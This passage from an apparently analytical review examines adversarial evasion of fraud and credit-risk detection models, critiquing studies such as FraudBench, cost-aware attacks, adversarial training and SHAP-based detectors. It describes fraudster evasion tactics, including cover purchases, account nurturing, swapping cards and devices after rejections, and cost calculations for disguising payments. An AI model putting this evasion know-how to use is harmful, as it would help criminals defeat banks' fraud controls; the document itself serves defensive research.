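The attacker in this experiment sees the insurer's whole network of claims and some of the labels, and trains its substitute model on the same data as the target. A corrupt employee might have that access, but a gang outside the company probably wouldn't. The attacker also chooses links freely, even though the insurer's experts defined what counts as a link. If claims that share a doctor are linked, for example, a fake claim that names a doctor is linked to all of that doctor's other claims, whether or not those links help the gang.

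### Rerouting transfers between criminal accounts

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on a network of money transfers. The data is synthetic and the task is to detect money laundering, but the setting is closer to payments than insurance claims are. The attacker has full knowledge of the model but can only redirect its own illicit transfers to accounts already involved in laundering, without adding accounts or transfers.

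Rerouting up to 5% of the illicit transfers lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%. Rerouting up to half of them lowered it by about a fifth at most. Random rerouting did much less damage, so in this case the attacker's choices mattered. Adversarial training reduced the drop to about what random rerouting caused in the undefended model, and changed PR-AUC on unaltered data by at most 1.3 percentage points. The defended model was tested with the same attack method used to train it, so a different kind of rerouting might do more damage.

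Even these restricted changes may not all be possible. The attack moves a transfer to a new recipient but leaves every other transfer unchanged. If the original recipient was supposed to pass the money on, that account now sends money it never received. A real gang would have to change the later transfers too, which might undo some of the disguise.

### What added payments and accounts cost

To add a payment, an attacker needs a working card or account and a merchant that will accept the payment, and the bank records it. Changing a number in a test file requires neither, and the attacker can undo the change.

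The added purchases may be the smallest expense in an attack, since cheap ones seem to work nearly as well as expensive ones. Fursov and colleagues limited the amount of a single added purchase on the first age dataset. The purchase changed 80% to 95% of predictions with limits of 3,000 or less, in a currency they don't name, and 96% to 99% with higher limits. These rates are far above the 53% that four purchases achieved in the black-box test, so they probably come from an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

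For a card thief, the greater drawback of cover purchases is that they may get the card blocked. Suppose each one has a 5% chance of doing so. After six purchases, the probability that the card still works is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the fraud would have passed 60% of the time without cover, it must pass about 82% of the time with cover to break even. No experiment described here includes this calculation.

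Fake insurance claims cost more. MonTi's budget averaged about 19 fake claims and 130 links per gang, and the gangs in the test data averaged 5.5 fraudulent claims. That is very roughly 30 fake claims for each additional fraud that GAGA missed, and 150 for each that CARE-GNN missed. The success rates count only the gang's original claims, so they don't show how many of the fake ones the insurer would catch. The links are also a risk to the gang, because an investigator who exposes one fake claim can follow them to the rest.

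*Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with the payment platform WeChat Pay, found that fraudsters there build up ordinary-looking transactions and commit fraud only occasionally. By the study's measure, they were 83.2% similar to honest users, compared with 41.8% in a commonly used dataset from Amazon. The study's defence generates extra links between similar accounts so that averaging over honest neighbours doesn't hide signs of fraud. It improved average precision by up to 43.95% over existing methods. An attacker who knew how the system generates those links might disguise their accounts differently.

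Han and colleagues describe the same practice at Ant, which they call account nurturing. They also describe a quicker attempt to get past the controls. After a rejection, the person switched cards but kept the same device and internet address. After another rejection, they changed both the card and the device but kept the address, and the third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. A model that links payments by address could connect all three. Ant's system retrieves payment histories during each payment but calculates the network part in advance, so accounts added as cover have no effect until the next update, but the network part also misses new suspicious links until then.

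Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, set prices for manipulating links and asked when a detector would do better without the network. One of their datasets contains simulated card payments, linked by card, merchant, location and type. Boosted trees that ignored the links had an area under the ROC curve of 0.845. Adding information about linked payments raised it to 0.869. When the attacker had a small budget and identity links were cheap, it fell to 0.551, little better than chance. Adversarial training raised the result under attack to 0.702, still below the 0.845 without links.

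They also tested a simple rule that ignores a type of link until a payment has a minimum number of them. This protects payments with few or no links, because adding one link can completely change their neighbours' average. The rule helped with only 2 of the 17 types of link they tested, including one in the card data, and only while the attacker couldn't add enough links to reach the minimum. Their procedure for choosing a model rejected the network in 82% of cases.

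The prices in this study are assumptions, and the researchers warn against treating the results as estimates of any deployed system's vulnerability. A bank could replace the assumed prices with figures from its own investigations, such as how long confirmed fraudulent accounts stayed open and how many ordinary payments they made before the fraud.

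## How the rules of the test change the measured robustness

Experiments on fraud models use different data, models and attacks as well as different rules for what the attacker can change, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the rules. Zeng and colleagues isolated that effect in FraudBench, which runs the same attack on the same trained models under different rules. They counted the valid records that changed the model's prediction, averaged over three runs. On a set of loan records, the count was 3.7 when they discarded invalid records after the attack and 2,832.3 when they kept every record valid during it. On a set of online payments, the same change in rules raised the count from 0 to 93.7, but it fell to 4.3 when the attacker could change only some features. In an earlier experiment on the same payment data under different rules, attacks changed about 45% of the models'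 correct decisions, so the count of 4.3 does not establish that a bank's model is safe.

### What makes an altered record valid

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and sorts the rules those studies impose on altered records. Structural rules apply to single features. For example, an amount must be positive, and a card can't be half Visa and half Mastercard. Other rules link features, such as a requirement that a total equal the sum of its parts. Mutability rules limit what the attacker can change. A borrower can ask for a smaller loan, for instance, but can't edit a credit bureau's files. The review counts mutability as part of feasibility, but testing it separately from the other rules helps, because a valid record may still require changes the attacker can't make.

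Of the 53 studies, 38 enforced structural rules, 33 considered which features an attacker can change, and 28 considered links between features. Only 13 did all three. One study measured success by the money a bank lost.

The Lending Club loan data in FraudBench contains a link that is easy to check. For a loan of L at a monthly interest rate r over t months, the monthly instalment is

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / [(1 + r)ᵗ − 1]

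A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.4308 / 0.4308, or about 332. Suppose an attack raises the loan to 10,200 and lowers the instalment to 325, because both changes mislead the model. At the same rate and term, the instalment on 10,200 would be about 339, so the altered record describes a loan that can't exist.

### One attack under different rules

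FraudBench uses four public datasets, with the Kaggle card data as the control. The IEEE-CIS data comes from a 2019 competition organised by the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society and the payment company Vesta. It covers 590,540 online payments and has 392 features, including the product code, card network, card type and many internal features that outsiders can't interpret. Fraud makes up 3.5% of the payments, about 250 times the European rate for card payments. Sparkov is a set of 1.3 million simulated card payments, 0.6% of them fraudulent.

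The 1.34 million Lending Club records are loans, and the model predicts default. A borrower can default without deceiving anyone, for example after losing a job, so the results on this dataset concern credit risk, not fraud. Zeng and colleagues included it because it has the richest rules of the four datasets.

The experiments used a random tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing, about 26,800 loans and 11,800 IEEE-CIS payments. The attack on the main target, a small neural network, used CAPGD, a gradient method that takes ten small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one. It could change any column by at most 0.1 in total, which for numerical features is a tenth of a standard deviation.

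In the unconstrained test, the attack can change every column and produce impossible records. The filtered test uses the same altered records but discards the invalid ones at the end. When the researchers enforce validity during the attack, they repair the record after every step. In the loan example, they would replace the instalment of 325 with 339 and continue the attack from there. The strictest test also applies a mask, which blocks changes to features that the attacker couldn't influence.

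The table shows results for the undefended neural network. "Valid changes" are altered records that obey all the rules and receive a different prediction from the original.

| Data | Rules | PR-AUC | Valid changes | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | No attack | 0.308 | – | – |
| Loans | Unconstrained | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.01% |
| Loans | Filtered afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.01% |
| Loans | Repaired during attack | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 7.7% |
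| Loans | Repaired, with mask | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 10.6% |
| IEEE-CIS | No attack | 0.433 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.075 | 0 | 0% |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered afterwards | 0.433 | 0 | 0% |
| IEEE-CIS | Repaired during attack | 0.079 | 93.7 | 0.8% |
| IEEE-CIS | Repaired, with mask | 0.412 | 4.3 | 0.04% |

The shares for IEEE-CIS are small partly because fraud is rare. The test set has about 413 frauds, so if every valid change were a fraud that the model now missed, 93.7 changes would be 23% of the frauds and 4.3 would be 1%.

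Filtering made the network look almost immune on both datasets because an attack that ignores the rules will nearly always break them. The filtered result therefore mainly reflects how often the attack breaks the rules, rather than the network's robustness. Zeng and colleagues also tried Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. Without any constraints, it left 39% of the altered loan records valid, compared with 0.1% for CAPGD on the same type of network.

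### Why the mask had opposite effects

On the loan data, limiting the attacker with a mask raised the number of valid changed predictions from 2,071 to 2,832. Dividing each count by the share of changed predictions that were valid shows that the attack changed about 2,830 predictions in both cases. The mask therefore raised the count by making the remaining quarter of the successful records valid, not by making the attack stronger.

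The likely reason is that the repair step mainly corrects the instalment, while the unmasked attack can still break other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The account counts come from a credit bureau, so the masked attack doesn't change them. Changing only fields that borrowers influence, such as the loan amount, income and purpose, was enough to do the same damage.

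On the IEEE-CIS data, the mask cut the total number of changed predictions from about 198 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the network relies mostly on features that a fraudster can't change. Their general point, that robustness depends on how much the features an attacker can change overlap with those the model relies on, is sound.

But the figure of 4.3 probably understates the risk because of how the experiment handles categories. It stores a category such as the card network as a row of zeros with a single 1. With a limit of 0.1, the attack can lower that 1 to 0.9 and raise another entry from 0 to 0.1. The repair step then sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original category. If the experiment followed the published formulas, the attacker could never switch to another card type, email provider or device, and could only change numerical features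 such as the amount by at most a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Counting changes that no fraudster wants

FraudBench counts a changed prediction in either direction, so a good borrower whom the model now rejects counts as much as a defaulter whom it now accepts. The paper doesn't give separate figures for the two cases.

The PR-AUC on the loan data suggests that the attack altered the records of both defaulters and borrowers who repaid. A fifth of the loans ended in default, so a random ranking would score about 0.20. The lowest possible score is about 0.107, which requires every defaulter to rank below every borrower who repaid. The reported 0.105 is effectively at that minimum, and small differences in the default rate or in how the software computes the area could explain the gap. Reversing the ranking this completely is much easier if the attack raises the risk scores of borrowers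 who repaid as well as lowering those of defaulters.

A fraudster has no reason to make other people's payments look suspicious. An auditor who repeats this kind of test should therefore alter only the frauds and report how many previously detected frauds now pass. The PR-AUC after the attack would then measure performance in a situation that a bank could face.

### Which model comes out best

CAPGD needs a gradient, which boosted trees don't have, so Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack to compare model types. The ensemble in the table below averages the fraud probabilities from a logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network.

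| Data | Model | PR-AUC, unconstrained | PR-AUC, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 |
| IEEE-CIS | XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 |
| IEEE-CIS | Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 |
| Loans | Neural network | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| Loans | XGBoost | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Loans | Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Neural network | 0.003 | 0.625 |
| Sparkov | XGBoost | 0.109 | 0.678 |
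| Sparkov | Ensemble | 0.074 | 0.507 |

On the IEEE-CIS data, the neural network falls from first in the unconstrained test to last after filtering, while XGBoost rises from last to first. On the loan data, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost. Zeng and colleagues rightly conclude that the rules of the test can change which model a bank would choose.

Neither ranking would help the bank much, though. CAPGD produced no valid records on the IEEE-CIS data, yet the table gives a filtered score of 0.433, the same as without an attack. The calculation must have used the original records in place of the invalid ones, although the paper describes the filtered score as covering only valid altered records. Filtered scores are therefore close to ordinary test scores, and the filtered ranking mostly shows which model is best when nobody attacks it. In the unconstrained ranking, the attacker can change features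 that no fraudster controls. Running the masked attack on all three models would give a useful comparison, but the researchers ran it only with CAPGD, which can't attack XGBoost.

Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. On the Kaggle card data, XGBoost had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, a method that uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump searches for the nearest record that the model misclassifies, so larger changes to the records may explain part of the difference.

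*TabularBench* (2024), a more general benchmark that includes the Lending Club data, uses a stronger attack that respects the rules. It tries CAPGD first, then runs a slower evolutionary search on the records CAPGD failed to disguise. Neural networks with similar scores on ordinary test data differed widely under this attack, and some ways of adding artificial training data improved these scores but made the models easier to fool. Zeng and colleagues leave testing with this attack to future work.

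### Putting a price on each change

A limit of a tenth of a standard deviation has no obvious meaning for a fraudster. Changing the device type on a payment may cost almost nothing, while making an account look six months older takes six months or the price of an old account. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replaced distance with money. They define the value of an attack to the fraudster as

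utility = gain − cost

where the gain is the payment's amount and the cost is the total price of the changes.

They tested this on the IEEE-CIS data with an attacker who could change only three features. Based partly on prices in criminal marketplaces, they assumed that changing the device type costs $0.10, the email provider $0.20 and the card type $20. If a $200 fraud passes after the attacker changes the device and email, its utility is $199.70. If the attacker also has to change the card type, the utility is $179.70. If a $15 purchase required a different card type, the attacker would give up, because the card would cost more than the fraud brings in.

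With a budget of $10, the attack changed the decision on 45% of the payments that the models had classified correctly, averaged over a logistic regression, boosted trees and a neural network called TabNet. A card costs more than $10, so these attacks changed only the device, the email provider or both, for 30 cents at most. Raising the budget to $30 increased the success rate to 57%. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model.

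This result differs sharply from FraudBench's 4.3 changed predictions, even though both experiments used the same data and gave the attacker only a few features. The most likely reason is that Kireev and colleagues let the attacker switch categories, which FraudBench's repair step prevents. The models also differ. Those of Kireev and colleagues were only 62% to 83% accurate on what appears to be balanced data, where guessing would be 50% accurate. When a model is uncertain, smaller changes to the input can push its predictions across the decision threshold.

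Their attacker can also get the model's score on any number of altered payments for free before making a real one. Counting the cost of failed attempts would lower the profits, perhaps below zero for small purchases.

Someone has to set these prices, and they differ between banks and over time. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by measuring the attacker's effort as the number of features changed and the size of each change. It also finds validity rules automatically by searching the data for combinations of values that almost never occur. In a dataset of websites, for example, it could learn that if every link on a page is empty, a fifth of them can't point to other sites.

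When Ben-Tov and colleagues used an older method of finding validity rules, their attack produced valid, misclassified records in 87.6% of cases. Earlier researchers using those rules had reached at most 60% and concluded that validity rules make models more robust. Their low success rate seems to have come from a weak attack, as in FraudBench's loan test.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested phishing, bank-marketing and income data, but no payment data. Rules learned automatically from past data are particularly risky in fraud detection, because a combination of values that is rare in that data may still be possible, and fraudsters may be the people most likely to produce it. A test that treats such records as invalid would miss those attacks. The number of changes is also a poor measure of an attack's cost when one change costs ten cents and another costs twenty dollars.

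*TabAttackBench* (2025) compares five attacks on eleven datasets by their success and their imperceptibility (how hard the changes are to notice). Fraudsters rarely need subtle changes. Kireev and colleagues add that imperceptibility is hard to define for payments, because it isn't clear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone counts as a small change.

### Whether adversarial training helps

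Zeng and colleagues tested three defences, using the masked attack on the payment and loan data. The table gives the PR-AUC under attack.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training did best on all three. On the loan data, the defended network scored slightly higher under attack (0.316) than the undefended one did without an attack (0.308). The defence may work very well, or it may stop this attack but not another. The researchers used CAPGD both to train the network and to test it, so the result needs checking with a different attack.

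Clipping pulls any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It was unlikely to stop an attack that moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. On the payment data it made the results worse, perhaps because extreme values help the model recognise fraud.

The ensemble's results are hard to interpret. On the IEEE-CIS data, it scored 0.030, below the 0.035 expected from a random ranking, while the neural network alone still scored 0.412. One of the ensemble's three members is XGBoost, which has no gradient, and the paper doesn't explain how the masked gradient attack was applied to it. On the Kaggle card data, where the attack was unconstrained, the ensemble scored highest at 0.794, and adversarial training made no clear difference.

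In a master's project at San José State University, *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems*, Kapdi (2026) also found that adversarial training helps on the IEEE-CIS data. Kapdi ran ten types of attack on five models, including XGBoost and a transformer, and reports that performance collapsed. The defence was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a model for giving different predictions to a record and its altered copy. The abstract mentions no rules on which records are valid or which features a fraudster can change. FraudBench's unconstrained attack also cut performance on this data, from 0.433 to 0.075, but none of the records it produced were valid. A collapse alone is therefore weak evidence that fraudsters could cause one.

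The value of adversarial training also depends on how much the attacker can spend. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, simulated a cost-aware fraudster on the IEEE-CIS data. They gave each feature a random price between 1 and 31 and repeated the experiment thirty times. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve. PGD, like CAPGD, is a gradient attack that takes many small steps.

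| Training | Attack budget of 20 | Attack budget of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.908 | 0.606 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.761 | 0.725 |
| TRADES | 0.722 | 0.684 |
| Tan and colleagues' system | 0.915 | 0.821 |

Both kinds of adversarial training did much worse than no defence against the fraudster with a small budget. They helped only when the fraudster could change several features. Without any attack, PGD training lowered the F1 score from 0.830 to 0.601. FraudBench's defence table doesn't show this loss because it gives only scores under attack. The loss can be much smaller. On real card payments, Melo and colleagues report that their method prevented performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks and reduced performance by less than 7% without an attack. Their method alters the raw features during training and carries each change through to the aggregated features,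 so the model learns from attacks closer to what a fraudster could do.

Tan and colleagues' own system uses prices to decide how far to rely on each feature. It trains a second model that ignores features at random and uses each one with probability

p = min(1, C / ΔU)

where C is the cost of faking the feature and ΔU is what the fraudster gains by faking it when the model uses it. If faking a feature costs $20 and gains $50, the model uses it 40% of the time. The expected gain is then 0.4 × 50 = $20, which only covers the cost, so faking it no longer pays. The system uses an ordinary model for most payments and switches to the second one when their scores differ by an unusual amount. In the simulation it knew the fraudster's true prices, which helps to explain its lead. When the researchers made its prices wrong by up to 300%, its F1 score fell by 6.5% on average.

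Any such defence should be compared with removing the features that the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues did this on the IEEE-CIS data by replacing the three changeable features with zeros. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, but the attacker had nothing left to change. Adversarial training against an attacker with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the features was the better choice. They also found that, on a set of home-loan applications, training a model to resist attackers with a fixed budget sometimes increased the profits of attackers who spent more on more valuable loans.

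### Testing on later payments

Zeng and colleagues split their data at random, ignoring when each payment took place, but a bank has to train on past payments and detect future frauds. With a random split, the model can learn from one payment in a fraud campaign and then be tested on another from the same week. This probably makes the models look better than they would be in use, and it prevents the test from showing whether a defence still works when fraudsters change their methods.

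Three runs are also too few to give reliable results where fraud is rarest. The test set from the Kaggle card data has only about ten frauds, and the neural network's PR-AUC without an attack was 0.683, with a standard deviation of 0.189 between runs. The differences between defences on that dataset could easily be due to chance. The large effects on the loan data are much more reliable because they barely varied between runs.

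Tan and colleagues, three of whom work at Ant Group, evaluated models on real payments from a large online payment company. They trained the models on payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on later payments, from 28 November to 28 January. In January, attacks on the company surged and doubled the share of money it lost to fraud. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detector and falsified their payments to exploit them. The researchers believe this is the first evaluation on real falsified payments.

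On these payments, three of the four kinds of adversarial training made TabNet worse. The undefended model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.751 and an F1 score of 0.550. PGD training lowered these to 0.650 and 0.544, and TRADES lowered them to 0.594 and 0.537. The fourth kind did slightly better than the undefended model, with 0.756 and 0.583. The fraudsters' changes were probably too large, or of the wrong kind, for models trained to resist small changes to every feature.

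Tan and colleagues' system reached 0.790 and 0.683. For this test, the company's security experts sorted the features by how expensive they are to fake. The paper doesn't say whether they did this before the January attacks. If they already knew which features the fraudsters had falsified, the test would favour the system. After the company deployed the system, daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%, and attackers moved to other payment platforms.

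## Detecting attacks from SHAP values

Unlike adversarial training, another proposal leaves the fraud model unchanged and adds a detector that uses the model's SHAP values, on the theory that a disguised payment gets its low score in an unusual way. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tried this on images and separated altered pictures from normal ones with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.97. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, caught at least 99% of altered network traffic records. Few tests have used tabular data, and no published test appears to have used payments. Payments would be harder because attacks are so rare. If 100 payments in 10 million were attacks, and a detector caught 95% of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the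 other payments, only about one in 1,050 alarms would be a real attack.

### What a disguised payment might look like

Suppose a fraud model gives the average payment log-odds of −4 and two other payments log-odds of −5, which is a fraud score of 0.7%. For each of the two, SHAP divides the difference of −1 from the average among four features.

| Feature | Ordinary purchase | Disguised fraud |
|---|---|---|
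| Amount | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Hour | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Merchant's recent fraud rate | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Device | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The ordinary purchase and the fraud have the same low score. Nothing about the ordinary purchase is suspicious, while the fraud's small amount and daytime hour outweigh the shop's bad record. Both payments pass because the bank applies its threshold only to the total. A detector that takes all four SHAP values as input could learn that large contributions in opposite directions are rare.

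However, an honest customer who buys a sandwich at lunchtime from the same shop would produce the same pattern as the fraud, so the detector would flag that purchase too.

A detector based on SHAP values cannot catch a fraud that matches a genuine payment in every feature. For a given model and set of background payments, exact SHAP values depend only on the payment's features, so the two payments receive identical attributions. The Milan attacker achieves part of this match by copying the victim's usual amounts and hours.

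For the same reason, SHAP values contain no information about the payment that the features lack. In a logistic regression with independent features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

which is the feature itself, shifted and multiplied by a fixed weight. The weighting may still be useful, because it makes the detector pay most attention to whatever matters most to the fraud model. But to find out whether SHAP earns its cost, a tester has to compare the detector with an equally good one trained on the features directly.

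### Tests on images

Fidel and colleagues started by distinguishing robust features from fragile ones. In a picture of a car, the wheels and windows are robust, because an attacker can't remove them without changing the picture a lot. The fragile features are faint patterns that help a neural network recognise cars but that tiny changes can destroy. The researchers expected the network to classify altered images mostly by their fragile features, and the SHAP values to show this.

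The method computes SHAP values for the neurons in the network's penultimate layer, which respond to larger patterns in the image, rather than for the pixels. Each value measures how much one neuron contributed to one of the ten possible classes, and together the values form the image's signature. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the layer has 64 neurons, so each signature has 640 numbers. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the layer has 128 neurons, so each signature has 1,280 numbers. A small neural network then learned to tell the signatures of normal images from those of successfully altered ones.

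In one example, an attack made the network classify an image of a car as a cat. The image's SHAP signature kept two of the five distinctive rows shared by the signatures of normal cars and gained part of a pattern found in those of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the two remaining rows correspond to robust features.

| Area under the ROC curve | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks included in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
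| Attacks left out of training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

The second row is encouraging because a bank can't train on attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the attacks left out of training were often similar to ones that remained. The researchers left out one combination of attack algorithm and distance measure at a time. When they tested on a version of an algorithm that limits the total change to an image, the training data could still include the version that limits the change to each pixel.

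About half of the test images were altered. The researchers describe detection as high for most attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would mean half a million false alarms in 10 million payments.

The method also needs adapting before it can work on most fraud models. Boosted trees have no layer of neurons, so a bank would have to compute SHAP values for the input features instead. Fidel and colleagues had fragile, barely visible changes in mind, but a thief doesn't need to keep changes small and could alter the transaction amount a lot. They left tests in other domains to future work.

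### A test on network traffic

The test by Sharma and colleagues is the closest to one on payments. Their data come from a laboratory network of 105 internet-connected devices, and each record has 39 features, such as packet counts, the protocol and the time between packets. A neural network classifies each record as harmless or malicious.

Their detector needs no examples of altered records. It is an autoencoder, which learns to compress SHAP values and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the error

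‖z − ẑ‖²

exceeds a threshold, where z is the record's SHAP values and ẑ is the rebuilt version. The researchers set the threshold at 0.02, based on the 99th percentile of errors on unaltered records. They compared the detector with one that used adversarial training. The table gives the number of mistakes per 10,000 records.

| | SHAP-based detector | Adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
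| Unaltered records flagged | 45 | 265 |
| Missed, fast gradient sign method | 52 | 1,023 |
| Missed, PGD | 0 | 790 |
| Missed, DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 |

DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an input that flips the model's decision. The paper describes the comparison detector as trained on adversarial examples in one place and only on unaltered data in another, so it's hard to say what the SHAP values added.

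The attacks changed the attributions a great deal. Under the fast gradient sign method, the time between packets rose from the 33rd most important feature to the 2nd. But the paper lists identical SHAP values for that method and DeepFool, to the last digit, for all 39 features. One set is probably a copy of the other, because two different attacks are unlikely to produce identical values, and the detector missed different numbers of records from each.

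A bigger problem in applying the result to payments is that the detector, as the paper defines it, trains only on the SHAP values of malicious records. A bank's equivalent would be trained only on ordinary frauds. Successful evasions are mixed in with genuine payments, so the false-alarm rate that matters is the one on genuine payments. Sharma and colleagues don't say whether their 10,000 unaltered test records included any harmless traffic. If they didn't, the 0.45% rate can't be used to estimate how many honest customers a bank would wrongly flag.

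The attacks may also have been too easy to catch. The paper limits the size of the changes but describes no rules for keeping records valid, and some of the features are protocol indicators that an attack could set to impossible values. In FraudBench's unconstrained test on the IEEE-CIS payments, a simple validity check would have stopped every successful attack without using SHAP values or flagging any genuine payments. A SHAP-based detector should therefore be tested only against altered records that pass such a check.

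Neither this test nor the one on images includes an adaptive attacker. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attackers.

### Falling similarity as an early warning

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, proposes a simpler use of SHAP values. The proposal is to explain a record before and after an attack, measure how similar the two explanations are, and treat a fall in similarity as an early warning. The main measure is cosine similarity. For SHAP values s before the attack and s′ after it,

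cos(s, s′) = (s · s′) / (‖s‖ × ‖s′‖)

The numerator is the sum of the two explanations' values multiplied feature by feature. The denominator is the product of their vector lengths, so the fraction equals 1 when both explanations have the same proportions.

Suppose a fraudulent transaction has attributions of 0.30 for the amount, 0.20 for the device and 0.10 for the merchant. Added to an average score of 0.02, these give a fraud score of 0.62. If the thief lowers the amount until its attribution is 0.05, the score falls to 0.37, and the cosine similarity between the original and altered attributions is 0.76. If the thief instead makes a change that halves all three attributions, the score falls to 0.32, but the similarity is exactly 1 because the proportions are the same. Both altered transactions pass a fraud threshold of 0.5, but the second can't be detected from the similarity, even though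 its score is lower.

The example also shows why a fall in similarity may add little information. The attributions sum to the difference between the score and the average score, so an attack that changes the score must also change the attributions. The similarity is an early warning only if it falls noticeably before the model's performance does.

Baviskar's demonstration uses a small neural network and data on credit default, not fraud. The fast gradient sign method lowered the area under the ROC curve from 0.735 to 0.658, and PGD lowered it to 0.6575. The paper states that the similarity of the explanations fell under both attacks, and further under PGD, but gives no similarity values and no false-alarm rate. Even the smallest attack reported, a fifth of the standard size, lowered the area under the curve to about 0.712. The paper gives no similarity for that attack either, so there is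 no evidence that the explanations changed before the area under the curve fell.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025), a second paper from the same month, does give values. It trains separate boosted-tree models on Lending Club loans made when stock markets were calm and on those made when markets were volatile. The table shows the effect of a PGD attack on 2,000 test loans from each period.

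| | Calm markets | Volatile markets |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve, no attack | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Area under the ROC curve, attack | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| Accuracy, no attack | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy, attack | 59.4% | 61.6% |
| Cosine similarity of SHAP values | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Combined stability index | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The combined index averages the cosine similarity, the agreement between feature rankings, and a language model's rating of how consistent the two explanations are. The paper proposes closer monitoring when the index falls below 0.75, a manual review below 0.65, and taking the model out of use below 0.50.

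In calm markets, the attack cut accuracy from 99.9% to 59.4% while the index stayed at 0.90, so none of the three alarms would have gone off. In volatile markets, accuracy fell by 38 percentage points and the index would have triggered only closer monitoring. On this evidence, the explanations appear to change less than the decisions, whereas an early warning would require the explanations to change first.

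Baviskar reaches the opposite conclusion by comparing a 24.4% fall in the index with an 8.77% fall in the area under the curve. But these figures measure different things, because the first is the difference between the calm and volatile periods, both under attack, and the second is between no attack and an attack within the volatile period. The experiment also tested each model against only one size of attack, so it can't show what changes first as an attack grows.

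The perfect scores without an attack are another reason for caution. Zeng and colleagues' models scored far below perfect on loans from the same source. Baviskar attributes the perfect result to features that separate the two groups well. It seems more likely that the data included facts recorded after the loan's outcome was known, such as repayments. SHAP values from such a model would mostly reflect that leaked information.

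Even with better evidence, a bank couldn't use this measure on live payments, because calculating it requires both the original record and the altered one, and the bank receives only the altered one. A tester who creates the attacks has both, so the measure could still help compare models before a bank deploys one.

### Comparing this month with last month

A bank that doesn't have the original payment can compare recent attributions with earlier ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) develops this approach for models whose correct answers arrive late, as fraud labels do. Comparing attributions can reveal changes that monitoring the scores would miss, because changes in attributions can cancel out. For example, if the amount starts to add 0.1 more to a typical score and the device 0.1 less, the attributions change but the scores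 look the same.

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) point out in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* that earlier studies, all on tabular data, tested whether attributions change but not whether they change early enough to be useful, before the model fails. Their paper tests the timing on models that classify small networks of linked points.

Their explanation of when a warning is possible applies easily to fraud. Suppose a model can recognise a type of fraud from either of two patterns. If the first pattern slowly disappears, the model switches to the second, so its attributions change immediately while its predictions stay correct. The warning lasts for as long as the model can rely on the second pattern. There is no warning if the model has no second pattern or if a change destroys both patterns together.

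The experiments mostly supported this. When the first pattern gradually disappeared from simulated networks, the main signal raised an alarm a median of 13 steps before the model's reliability fell. When both patterns collapsed at once, the alarm came one step late. A change in the background density of links ruined the model's reliability in all 30 runs, and the signal never raised an alarm. On real transaction networks, the signal gave advance warning in all 15 runs, by a median of 27 steps, and raised no false alarms in 15 stable runs, but the researchers had introduced the change themselves and in stages.

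These experiments involve gradual change and do not include attackers. An evasion attack resembles the sudden case because the attacker changes each payment so that it crosses the threshold immediately. A campaign in which thefts grow over two months, as in the Milan simulation, might leave more time for detection.

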